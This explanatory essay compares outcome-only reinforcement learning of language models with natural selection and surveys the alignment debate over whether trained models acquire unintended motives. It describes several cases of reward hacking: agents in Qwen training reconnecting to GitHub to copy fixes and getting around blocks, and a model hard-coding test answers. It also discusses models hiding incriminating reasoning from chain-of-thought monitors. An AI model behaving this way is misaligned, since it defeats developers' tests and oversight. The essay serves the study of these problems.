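# Outcome-only feedback in evolution and reinforcement learning, and the supervision of reasoning and internals

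## What natural selection and model training each respond to

Outcome-based feedback is a training signal computed only from the final result, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the scores determine how the model changes. AI safety researchers often compare this stage with natural selection. Selection also worked from a result, reproduction, and it produced animals motivated mostly by other things, such as food, warmth, sex and status. If training on outcomes works in a similar way, a model could score well for reasons its developers didn't intend and can't see from the score. Unlike evolution, developers can look at how the model reached its result and train on what they find.

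### How selection works

Natural selection requires that members of a population differ in ways that affect their survival and reproduction, and that offspring inherit these differences. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed roughly these conditions in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, so they catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more pups, which inherit their long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population.

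A standard model of a gene with two versions, A and a, makes plain how little information the process uses. Let $p$ be the share of A in the population and $q = 1 - p$ the share of a. Every animal carries two copies of the gene. Write $w_D$ for the fitness (roughly, the reproductive success) of animals with two copies of A, $w_H$ for those with one of each, and $w_R$ for those with two copies of a. The share of A in the next generation is then

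$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

Suppose that A lengthens a wolf's legs, that both versions start equally common, and that the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The share of A then rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation. Suppose instead that A changes only why a wolf hunts, so that wolves with one version chase deer because they are hungry and wolves with the other because they enjoy the chase. A motive enters the equation only through its effect on $w$, so if both kinds raise equally many pups, the three fitnesses are equal and the equation reduces to $p' = p$. Chance can still shift the shares in a real population, but selection favours neither motive.

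Cosmides and Tooby made the same point about mechanisms in general in *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987), an early statement of evolutionary psychology. Selection rearranges tissues and molecules, and an arrangement persists because of its effects. Different arrangements can have the same effect. For example, humans and pitcher plants both digest animal tissue, with quite different physiology. A herring gull chick pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, and one could presumably build a silicon robot that responds to the dot in the same way.

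This indifference has a limit, because two motives that produce the same behaviour on an ordinary day may produce different behaviour in a famine. If famines are common enough, selection will favour one of the motives. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used this kind of reasoning in 1998 to argue that evolution could have produced real altruism. A parent who wants the child to be well may care for it more reliably than one who only wants relief from its crying. Philosophers still dispute the argument; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cite a 2007 critique by Stich and a 2011 response by Schulz. According to Cosmides and Tooby, how closely selection fits an animal to a situation depends on how common the situation was, how long it kept recurring, and how much it affected fitness.

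Many evolutionary psychologists conclude that hunger and lust led to surviving children often enough in the environments where people evolved, and that the process never required anyone to want to spread their genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warned against a "seductive error": because feedback in evolution looks a bit like goal-seeking, people mistake evolution's supposed goal for the organism's. They described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes this passage and uses taste as an example. If human taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Writers on AI dispute whether any of this applies to trained models.

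### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. The connections between units have strengths called weights, and training changes these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into a long first stage and a shorter second one.

The first stage is pretraining. The network processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

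Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and each attempt receives a score. A formula called the policy gradient, or a related one, uses the scores to change the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The score may come from human preferences or, where a program can check the answer, from that check. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models that write software, describes fine-tuning as "learning from examples" and reinforcement learning as "learning from outcomes".

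In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that turns inputs into probabilities of outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning and the output.

Real training is more complicated than this outline. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained an existing base model on trillions more tokens, mostly code and web text, then fine-tuned it on material that included records of coding work they had checked by running the code. They then trained several specialist versions, two of them with reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' abilities.

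### What a test score records

For example, a model might be given a bug report and a program that counts the days between two dates but gets leap years wrong. The model can read files and run commands before submitting a changed program. A script then runs unit tests, which check that the code returns the expected output, and awards 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that code models are usually trained this way, by running the program in a sealed-off environment and returning a binary signal.

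Developers can produce such tasks in bulk. Qwen Team planted bugs in working code and kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it and passed again after the bug was removed. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages, none of which needs human grading.

Here are five rollouts that the leap-year task might produce.

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Found that the program lacked the leap-year rule and added it | 1 |
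| Misdiagnosed the bug, rewrote the function for a bad reason and removed the error by accident | 1 |
| Guessed which dates the tests use and wrote in the expected answers for those dates | 1 |
| Found the published fix on the internet and pasted it in | 1 |
| Understood the bug perfectly and made a typing mistake in the last line | 0 |

The score is useful because a program that fails its tests is usually not worth having. But it gives the four passing rollouts the same credit, and it rates the near miss no higher than an empty file. More thorough tests would help with some of this. If the script tried a thousand random dates, the hard-coded answers would fail. But the honest repair, the lucky one and the pasted one might be identical, character for character, and then no test of the program could distinguish them. Similarly, natural selection does not favor one wolf over another if they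 hunt from different motives but raise equally many pups.

The less creditable rollouts resemble real cases. *TritonRL* (2025), which concerns models that write kernels (low-level programs for graphics chips), mentions a known failure in which a model passes the unit tests by calling ready-made PyTorch functions instead of writing the kernel. Alibaba's Qwen Team encountered the copied fix in training. The team had taken the standard precaution of removing the links and version history through which an agent might find the later, corrected code. As reinforcement learning went on, the agents began to reconnect their local copies to GitHub, which hosts the originals, or to download the history with other commands. The team could not cut off the network because agents need it for legitimate jobs such as installing software, so it blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network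 keyword, and told the agent why. After reading through rollouts by hand, the team reported that the blocker had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing the intended task. It could not have been detected from the score alone, because a copied fix also passes. "Outcome only" is also often an approximation. For example, the same team subtracted reward for rollouts that ran too long and penalised badly formed commands at the exact tokens where they occurred.

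### Where else a developer can look

A developer who wants to know more than the score can look at the written steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feedback on the final result from process supervision, which is feedback on each step of the reasoning. The paper uses school mathematics problems, where each line of the solution is a step and the last line is the answer. A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a grader who checks only the answer will miss them. In the leap-year task, a grader could mark the claim "the program treats 1900 as a leap year" true or false without running any tests.

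People often rely on process when outcomes are scarce. The research organisation Ought, which argued in 2022 for supervising process over outcomes, gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

The steps are part of the chain of thought, which is all the working a model writes before it answers or acts. Grading each step separately can miss the purpose of the whole. For example, a chain of thought might say that the project is on GitHub, that the maintainers fixed this bug in March, and that the clone command will download their fix. Every step may be true, but only a reader who considers them together will notice that the model is about to copy the answer. Closer reading can't solve a second problem, which is that the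 chain of thought does not necessarily reflect the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does.

The network generates text from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. People can't read activations the way they read a sentence, but researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that estimates some property from them, such as whether the model is uncertain of a fact it has just stated. In the leap-year case, a useful probe would distinguish a repair the model worked out from one it copied. Training that probe would require examples with trustworthy labels, which may be hard to get.

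Supervising a model's written reasoning is not the same as supervising the internal computation that produces it. Ought argued that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since each layer ends up with whatever weights make the whole network work well. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing system whose dynamics network takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Training optimised all of MuZero's parts together for reward and mutual consistency, so the dynamics network, despite its name, need not contain anything a person would recognise as the rules of chess. Similarly, a grader who approves every step of a written argument has approved an output of the network, which many different internal computations could have produced.

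### Reading, rewarding and holding out

Once a developer can examine any of this material, what they do with the findings matters a great deal. Suppose a second model monitors the chain of thought in the leap-year task and finds the sentence "the tests only use dates in 2024, so I will return 366".

The developer may read the monitor's report without including its result in the score. An engineer who reads the report may then write better tests or decide against releasing the model.

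The developer may instead make the reward depend on what the monitor reads, by deducting a point whenever the monitor flags a rollout. Training then favours unflagged rollouts, whether the model repaired the program properly or hard-coded the answers as before and left out the incriminating sentence. Both kinds receive full reward, so which becomes more common depends on which the model produces more readily. Discarding flagged rollouts and fine-tuning on the rest also counts as rewarding, because the monitor's verdicts still shape the weights.

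A developer can also hold some checks out of training. If the score depends on what the monitor flags, the developer can run a probe on the activations, or have a person inspect a sample of the submitted programs, without letting the results affect the score. If the monitor stops flagging problems but the inspector still finds hard-coded dates, the developer knows that training has changed the text the monitor reads more than the model's behavior.

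Uesato and colleagues used human judgments of reasoning steps for both training and evaluation. Human annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and these labels were used to train a reward model whose scores served as feedback in some training runs. For the evaluation, raters examined the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten models, and Uesato and colleagues used those ratings only for measurement.

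A probe can be held out from training to a greater or lesser degree. If a team repeats a training run with different settings until the probe's results look clean, and then releases that version, it has selected on the probe even though no weight update used it. This pressure is far weaker than that of thousands of updates, but it is of the same kind, and a check that many teams consult for many months loses some of its independence.

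Natural selection had no counterpart to any of the three. Nothing in the process described a wolf's motive, so there was no description to reward or to compare with the wolf's later behaviour. Animals do read one another's intentions, and a wolf whose packmates distrust it may raise fewer pups, but that distrust affects later generations only through the number of pups.

This raises two questions for AI training. Does reinforcement learning on outcomes alone leave a model's motives as undetermined as natural selection left those of animals? When developers add feedback on reasoning steps, the chain of thought or activations, how much access to the model's cognition do they gain that selection never had, and what limits that access?

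## Does the argument from evolution apply to reinforcement learning?

The argument that it does has five steps.

1. Natural selection responded only to outcomes, meaning how well an animal survived and reproduced.
2. In the environments where animals evolved, many different motives would have led to equally good outcomes.
3. Selection therefore produced whichever of those motives was easiest to reach from the animals that already existed.
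4. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also responds only to outcomes, and many different motives would earn a model the same score.
5. It will therefore produce whichever of those motives is easiest to reach, which need not be the one its developers had in mind.

The modest version of the argument concludes only that a good score doesn't establish a good motive. Human evolution is enough to support this, since one example shows that something can happen. Many people who use the argument also conclude that powerful AI systems will probably end up with motives very far from the intended ones. The argument supports this stronger conclusion only if training resembles evolution in whatever respects made human motives diverge from reproduction, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

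### Yudkowsky, Soares and Doomimir

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that training a model hard on an exact loss function, a formula for how badly the model did, doesn't give it an internal copy of that function to pursue in new circumstances. His evidence is that evolution, which he regards as the only known case of an outside optimisation process producing general intelligence, produced people who don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness. This measure counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, weighted by how closely related they are.

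Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect the same from other processes. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so training corrects it, but training doesn't correct a motive that fits every training case and would go wrong only elsewhere. He also found the timing in the human case ominous. Contraception and other modern technology separated human behaviour from reproduction long after farming began, in a burst that was very short by evolutionary standards, so anyone who had judged humans by their earlier record would have had little warning.

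Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online companion, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains why the easiest motive to reach would be the wrong one. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and the instinct grew into a compulsion. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but it would need a brain that understood how winter, eating and mating are connected. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had such a brain. Similarly, in humans, genes could link an existing reward system to the sensation of sweetness far more easily than to the concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI developers are in the position of natural selection rather than of engineers, because they push a model until it behaves as they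 want without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour.

Their main example from current AI is flattery. Training often reinforced models for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this left the models with something like a basic drive to flatter, comparable to the squirrel's compulsion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the argument from evolution concerns motives that score equally well. If people gave flattering answers higher ratings, flattery scored better than honesty, and the models learned what the score favoured. A better example, from the same page, is the ambiguity between helping people and getting them to say they were helped. The two earn identical scores as long as the raters are never fooled. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* generalises the point and describes at least three families of motivation that would do as well as possible when training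 selects on behaviour.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a pessimist called Doomimir makes the argument, saying that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivations. Doomimir says that parents love their children, but that love has become less closely tied to copying genes as people have found more ways to look after those they love. Doomimir thinks that if people could one day move their minds onto computers, they would see no reason to take their DNA with them. Doomimir's opponent, Simplicia, makes a version of most of the objections below.

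### Gradient descent can reach every weight

Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would improve or worsen the result, then moves all the weights a little in the better direction. Evolution has no equivalent calculation. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and an animal's genes succeed or fail together.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope relied on this difference in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They called AI systems "white boxes", unlike human brains. They argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would make the plan less likely to recur, because training could take apart the circuits behind it and rebuild them to improve performance directly.

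Soares objected, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on in it. Pope replied in a comment on it that this missed the point, because an optimiser with access to a system's weights controls the system better than one without that access, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works.

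Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* (2023) that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without losing it. So at least one kind of learning system does not overwrite hidden motives. He guessed that this is because the brain edits desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, in which case Belrose and Pope's claim could still hold for language models. Belrose questioned the example, asking why anyone should expect the human reward system to remove every secret desire.

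Byrnes's example suggests that, in general, training creates pressure to remove a secret plan if the plan takes up capacity without contributing to the score, but not if the motive behind the plan also helps to earn the score. In the leap-year example, gradient descent can change every weight involved in hard-coding the answers, but because the rollout scored 1, it changes them in a way that makes hard-coding more common.

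Belrose and Pope therefore object to the comparison between steps 3 and 5. Gradient descent can find solutions that mutation would never reach, so the motives that are easy to reach in training may be quite different from those in evolution, and wasteful motives may not last. But the direction of every adjustment still comes from the score, and being able to change every weight doesn't give the optimiser any information about whether the motive was good.

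### Evolution shaped a learner, not its lessons

Pope's main objection, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), is that the analogy compares the wrong things. Pope describes evolution as a search over genomes. Each genome built a brain with a learning algorithm and some reward circuitry, and that brain then learned for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. Nearly everything the animal learned is lost when it dies.

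Pope was arguing specifically against the "sharp left turn", the prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable while its good behaviour fails to keep up. In Pope's view, this happened to humans because culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes did. For AI to repeat this for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considered such a design obviously reckless. Developers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model directly.

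Byrnes accepts much of this. Answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he said it was basically correct that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm that operates within a lifetime. He contrasted this with the view of Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, and others that such learning matters less, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that view. The disagreement matters because if the genome specifies human motives in some detail, selection produced those motives directly and the analogy is fairly close. If the genome specifies only some rewards and the rest comes from experience, then a person's ambition to become a cellist is several steps removed from anything selection acted on.

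Part of the argument still holds on Pope's account. Selection produced the reward circuitry, which makes sugar pleasant regardless of its effect on health or number of descendants. So selection on outcomes did create a stand-in for reproduction, even if only in the circuitry. Pope's objection undermines the inference from how far adult human values have strayed to how far a model's values will stray, because there was no second learning process between the developer and the model.

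In 2023, little in reinforcement learning resembled an animal's unsupervised lifetime. Models now often write at great length before they answer, and outcome-based training gives feedback only at the end, so a very long chain of thought looks a little like such a lifetime. The resemblance is partial because a model keeps what training taught it from one attempt to the next, whereas a newborn animal doesn't inherit what its parents learned. Developers can also base feedback on what the chain of thought contains, while natural selection had no way to write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes.

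Pope's objection to the comparison in step 4 doesn't cast doubt on the claim that selection responded only to outcomes. If anything, selection acts on motives less directly in his account than in the original argument.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia also questions whether human motives have strayed at all. People say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows the farmer picks are by definition the fittest. Fitness only measures how strongly the farmer favoured the good milkers. By the same standard, Simplicia suggests, nature optimised humans not for fitness but to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease, and people still want to do most of those things.

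The peppered moth is an example of this in nature. When soot darkened the trees near English factories, birds ate more of the pale moths, and dark ones became more common. Pale moths spread again when the air became cleaner. "Selection for fitness" describes both changes, even though they favored opposite colors.

On this view, contraception is a less clear example of divergence. Desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because human infants die without years of care. Some foraging societies also limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. People evolved to want several things, including children, and to weigh them according to circumstances. People who use contraception may be doing the same weighing in changed circumstances.

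The first of two good replies is that the new description fits almost any result. If humans had ended up caring only about painting, one could say that evolution had selected them to paint. To be useful, the description would have to predict which motives a process will produce before anyone sees them. Simplicia accepts this requirement, and thinks that aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that civilised ones would care about "sex and sugar and fun". Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have, but says they could also foresee what language models will care about, which won't be helpfulness and honesty. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception would have been very hard to predict. Nobody made the prediction at the time, so this part of the disagreement is hard to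 settle from the human case.

The other reply is that the gap is large whatever we call it. A man today could easily have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men want to. Men's motives evolved before sperm banks existed, and the worry about AI is likewise that a motive that worked well enough in training will lead to different results when a new option appears.

Simplicia's point shows that the argument is imprecise. Steps 1 to 3 make it sound as if evolution wanted reproduction and failed to get it, but evolution has no intentions. A developer writing a test script does, and would be disappointed to learn that a model had only learned to satisfy the script, even though the model became exactly what training selected for. The objection also doesn't affect the claim about outcomes, since "selected to hunt" means selected for the results of hunting.

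### More feedback, and a model that already has the concepts

Evolution got very little information from each life. Simplicia describes selection as an extreme case of sparse reward, in which the only information about which genes are good is how common each has become. Many designs can satisfy such a signal, so the one that emerges depends on accidents of the environment. Developers, by contrast, can specify the output they want for billions of inputs. Simplicia guesses that neural networks tend towards the simplest function that fits, and that the simplest function fitting so much text really is a predictor of text, with no hidden agenda.

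This is an objection to the second half of step 4, the claim that many motives would earn the same score. It is strongest for pretraining and for fine-tuning on examples, where every token has a target. Doomimir answers that developers then "immediately subjected it to reinforcement learning". An outcome score for the leap-year task is one number for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, which is much closer to counting pups than to giving every token a target.

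Simplicia also defends reinforcement learning. Developers often penalise a model for producing outputs that the model they started from would almost never have produced, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Simplicia also sees little danger in using "a little bit of reinforcement learning for steering" if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, by copying how humans solve problems. This position is reasonable, but using only a little reinforcement learning has become a harder condition to meet. The Qwen Team's 800,000 automatically graded bugs are more than a little bit of steering. Adding tasks helps to separate motives that lead to the same behaviour on one task but not on another, though it can't separate motives that lead to the same behaviour on all the training tasks.

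Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck". He wrote that readers who raise it will give great weight to cases in which no general intelligence emerged and little to the one case in which it did. He has a point, but we can't tell from a single case which of its features mattered. If human motives strayed because selection supplied so little information, a process that supplies far more may turn out differently.

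*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay replying to the 2025 book, points out another advantage of pretraining. The human genome contains no concept of inclusive fitness, and people took thousands of years to arrive at it. A language model can define the concept and give a sensible account of what its developers want from it. This counts against the story about squirrels. Squirrels needed a crude compulsion because they had to survive before they could understand anything. A language model already understands bugs, tests and honest work when reinforcement learning begins, so the motive its developers intend might be among the easiest for training to reach.

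Pretraining might make the intended motive easy to learn, but it might do the same for others. The essay grants that understanding a goal is different from having it. A pretrained model also understands what examiners look for and how people cheat, so it could learn either "fix the bug" or "make the tests pass", and a score that is the same for both doesn't favor either one. Pretraining does change which motives count as easy in step 3. The easy motives were crude in animals because animals were, but in a model they can be as sophisticated as anything in the training text. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the intended motive more likely, because the analogy with evolution can't settle it.

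### Developers choose the test and can change it

No one could adjust natural selection when it started to go wrong. Pope's essay *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* gives the example of ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not select against a taste for it. Developers who see a model doing something they dislike, however, can add the situation to training and penalise the behaviour.

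The breeding of dogs might therefore be a better comparison than natural selection. According to the essay *Selective breeding*, people chose both the environments dogs lived in and the behaviour that earned them a place by the fire. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces. They seem to have become fond of people rather than merely learning to act as if they were. The essay doesn't claim that a similar result would be good enough for a very powerful AI, and it raises the possibility that superintelligent dogs would replace humans with better owners.

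The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reach a similar view from biology. Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones, and they reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, variations are small and undirected, and traits pass only from parent to offspring. AI engineers, by contrast, redesign whole systems at once, copy ideas from unrelated systems, and choose changes because they have some idea of what the changes will do. Selection of this kind can favour docility, as it did in farm animals. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish systems would be favoured if AI systems escaped supervision, reproduced by themselves and competed as wild animals do.

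Yudkowsky would reply that revision works only on failures that developers can see and survive. In the MIRI list, he stresses that the first serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful system may also be the last, and that a system which understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to mislead. A dog breeder doesn't have to worry that a puppy is behaving well only while it is watched. The strength of this reply depends on whether models develop hidden motives before they can hide them well.

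Unlike the other objections, this one bears directly on the claim that only outcomes count. Step 4 is true of a script that awards 1 or 0, but less true of the rest of the training process. Alibaba's tests gave copied fixes full marks, but people who read the rollouts noticed the copying and changed the environment. Through the developers, information about how the model had reached its results influenced training. A dog breeder can do something similar by watching a litter play, but can do little more than watch behaviour.

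### Hens, beetles and foxes

Doomimir also gives two examples of breeding going wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate one another's larvae rather than insects that bred less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia replies that these results would surprise only a breeder who hadn't thought carefully about what was being selected. For hens, there is good evidence on what happens when breeders reconsider what they are selecting for.

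William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, published the best-known experiment in 1996. A hen can raise her egg count relative to her neighbours' by laying more or by bullying them, and her individual record doesn't show which she did. Muir housed hens from the same father together and kept or rejected each family based on how the whole cage did. Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as for unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Muir and James Craig also tested a commercial strain that breeders had developed largely on individual performance. In cages of twelve, with beaks untrimmed, roughly nine in ten of the commercial hens died, compared with about two in ten from Muir's line.

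Like other breeders, Muir selected hens only on outcomes, in this case survival and egg counts, so his method could not distinguish a placid hen from a timid one. Bullying stopped being an advantage because the victims' eggs now counted too. Hens in the same cage were also close relatives, so a hen that spared its cagemates was helping copies of its own genes, which probably made the change faster. The experiment does not contradict the first premise, or the second, since more than one temperament could produce a peaceful cage. But the practical result depended heavily on which outcome Muir chose. Testing the leap-year program on random dates would likewise change the outcome being measured.

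The fox experiment comes closer to selecting a motive. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, selecting them only for how they responded to people. Experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and later allowed only a small fraction, the tamest, to breed. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with Belyaev and continued it after his death, reported that 18% of the tenth generation were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters as dogs do. After about forty years the share was 70–80%. The foxes' stress hormone levels had also fallen. Some had floppy ears or piebald coats, although later researchers pointed out that the founders came from farms that had bred foxes for decades and that some of these traits were already present.

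Belyaev's team scored behaviour, and a fox might let a hand approach because it likes people or because little frightens it. The hormone measurements matter because they weren't part of the selection test. They indicate that the foxes had become less fearful, not simply better at tolerating fear. So selecting on a well-chosen behaviour can change the underlying disposition. But the experiment had a great advantage over AI training, because a fox doesn't know it is being tested and so can't behave well just for the test. This made a tame disposition the easiest way to pass.

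### When other minds judge motives

In social species, an animal's prospects depend partly on how others judge it. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people could do well in a business venture, but each could cheat without being caught. A purely self-interested person would cheat, so no one who knew this would go into business with them. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat makes a valuable partner, as long as other people can tell. Frank argued that people can sometimes tell from blushing, tone of voice and other signs that are hard to fake. In an experiment he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers talked for half an hour before playing a game in which each could cooperate or cheat in private. They predicted one another's choices better than chance.

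If Frank is right, two people who have behaved identically so far may still fare differently, because others respond to the motives they detect. That weakens the second premise for social animals, since fewer motives are equally successful. The first premise remains literally true, since a trustworthy disposition still spreads only through surviving children. But the partnership succeeded because of a judgment about someone's character, so selection can indirectly favour a motive because of what it is.

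Detection also creates an incentive to fake. Frank expected both honest people and cheats to persist. If nearly everyone were honest, no one would bother to check, and cheats would prosper. As cheats became common, checking would become worthwhile again. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky predicts a similar difficulty for AI training, where optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

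People also have reasons to care about their reputations that an AI system may lack. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) lists reputation among the mechanisms that support cooperation in nature, since helpful individuals are more likely to receive help. He argues that it would fail with advanced AI, which would have nothing to gain from returning favours to humans. This argument applies to an AI system that no longer depends on people, but a model in training does depend on them, because its developers decide which version to keep and can base that decision on what they think of its motives.

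Byrnes believes that human brains contain something even closer to the supervision of thought. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world (*Self-dialogue*). Most textbook reward functions are behaviorist, including the unit test that awards 1 or 0. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that the human drives behind morality, norm-following and self-image are not. On his account, the brain's reward system applies a rudimentary form of interpretability to the rest of the brain, so a person can feel bad about merely considering a betrayal. This is a hypothesis about circuits that neuroscientists have not fully mapped. If it is correct, natural selection produced brains that reward and punish their own thoughts, even though selection itself never responded to thoughts.

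## What an outcome score can and cannot determine

Much of the dispute over evolution depends on what a training process can select when it has only scores. For reinforcement learning, we can derive this from the formula for the average score.

### Models that the score cannot separate

Write $\theta$ for all of a model's weights, $x$ for a training task and $y$ for a rollout. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the rollout $y$ when it attempts $x$. If $R(x,y)$ is the score, the model's expected outcome reward is

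$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\Big]$$

This is the average score the model would get if it attempted the training tasks very many times. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ to raise this average.

The weights enter the formula only through $\pi_\theta$, so two networks that produce the same rollouts with the same probabilities on every training task have the same $J$, whatever happens inside them. For example, one network might apply the rule for leap years while another looks up each year in a memorised table. If the table contains every year in the training tasks, both networks have the same $J$. A single training task with a year outside the table could give the first network a higher $J$.

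When the score depends only on the final result, $J$ determines even less about the model. Two models that submit the same programs with the same frequencies have the same $J$, even if their chains of thought are completely different.

Developers usually add other terms to the score, such as a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this penalty at every token, so it affects the chain of thought, but it depends on the weights only through the model's outputs. Weight decay, another common term, depends on the weights directly because it steadily pulls them all towards zero. It can distinguish between two networks with identical outputs, but it favours the one with smaller weights, which may not be the one with the better motive.

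### What the policy gradient adds

To raise $J$, an algorithm needs to know which way to move each weight. A little calculus gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the rollout, and $y_{<t}$ is everything that came before it.

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training tasks and over rollouts that the model itself produces, so a repair that the model never attempts contributes nothing to the average, however good it is.

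The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is a list with one entry for each weight, measuring how much a slight increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the token the model wrote. The algorithm computes the list by working backwards through the network's layers, so the entries depend on how the network is connected. Belrose and Pope were right that gradient descent can adjust every weight.

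$R(x,y)$ is a single number for the whole rollout, and it multiplies every entry in the list. In a model with a billion weights, one rollout produces a billion entries, and the score can only scale them all by the same factor, reversing their signs if the score is negative. Everything else in the list comes from the model's probabilities for the tokens it generated.

Xi and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each token's multiplier is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, with later rewards discounted. Under outcome supervision, every reward except the one at the last token is zero. Each token's multiplier is then the final score, and any discount depends only on how far the token is from the end. Under process supervision, a reward model also scores the end of each reasoning step, so tokens in different steps can have different multipliers.

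### Climbing the same hill by trial and error

An algorithm can also raise $J$ without looking inside the network at all. In evolution strategies, it makes $n$ copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, scores the copies, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta + \sigma \varepsilon_i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

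Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. In practice the algorithm estimates each copy's $J$ from a limited number of rollouts.

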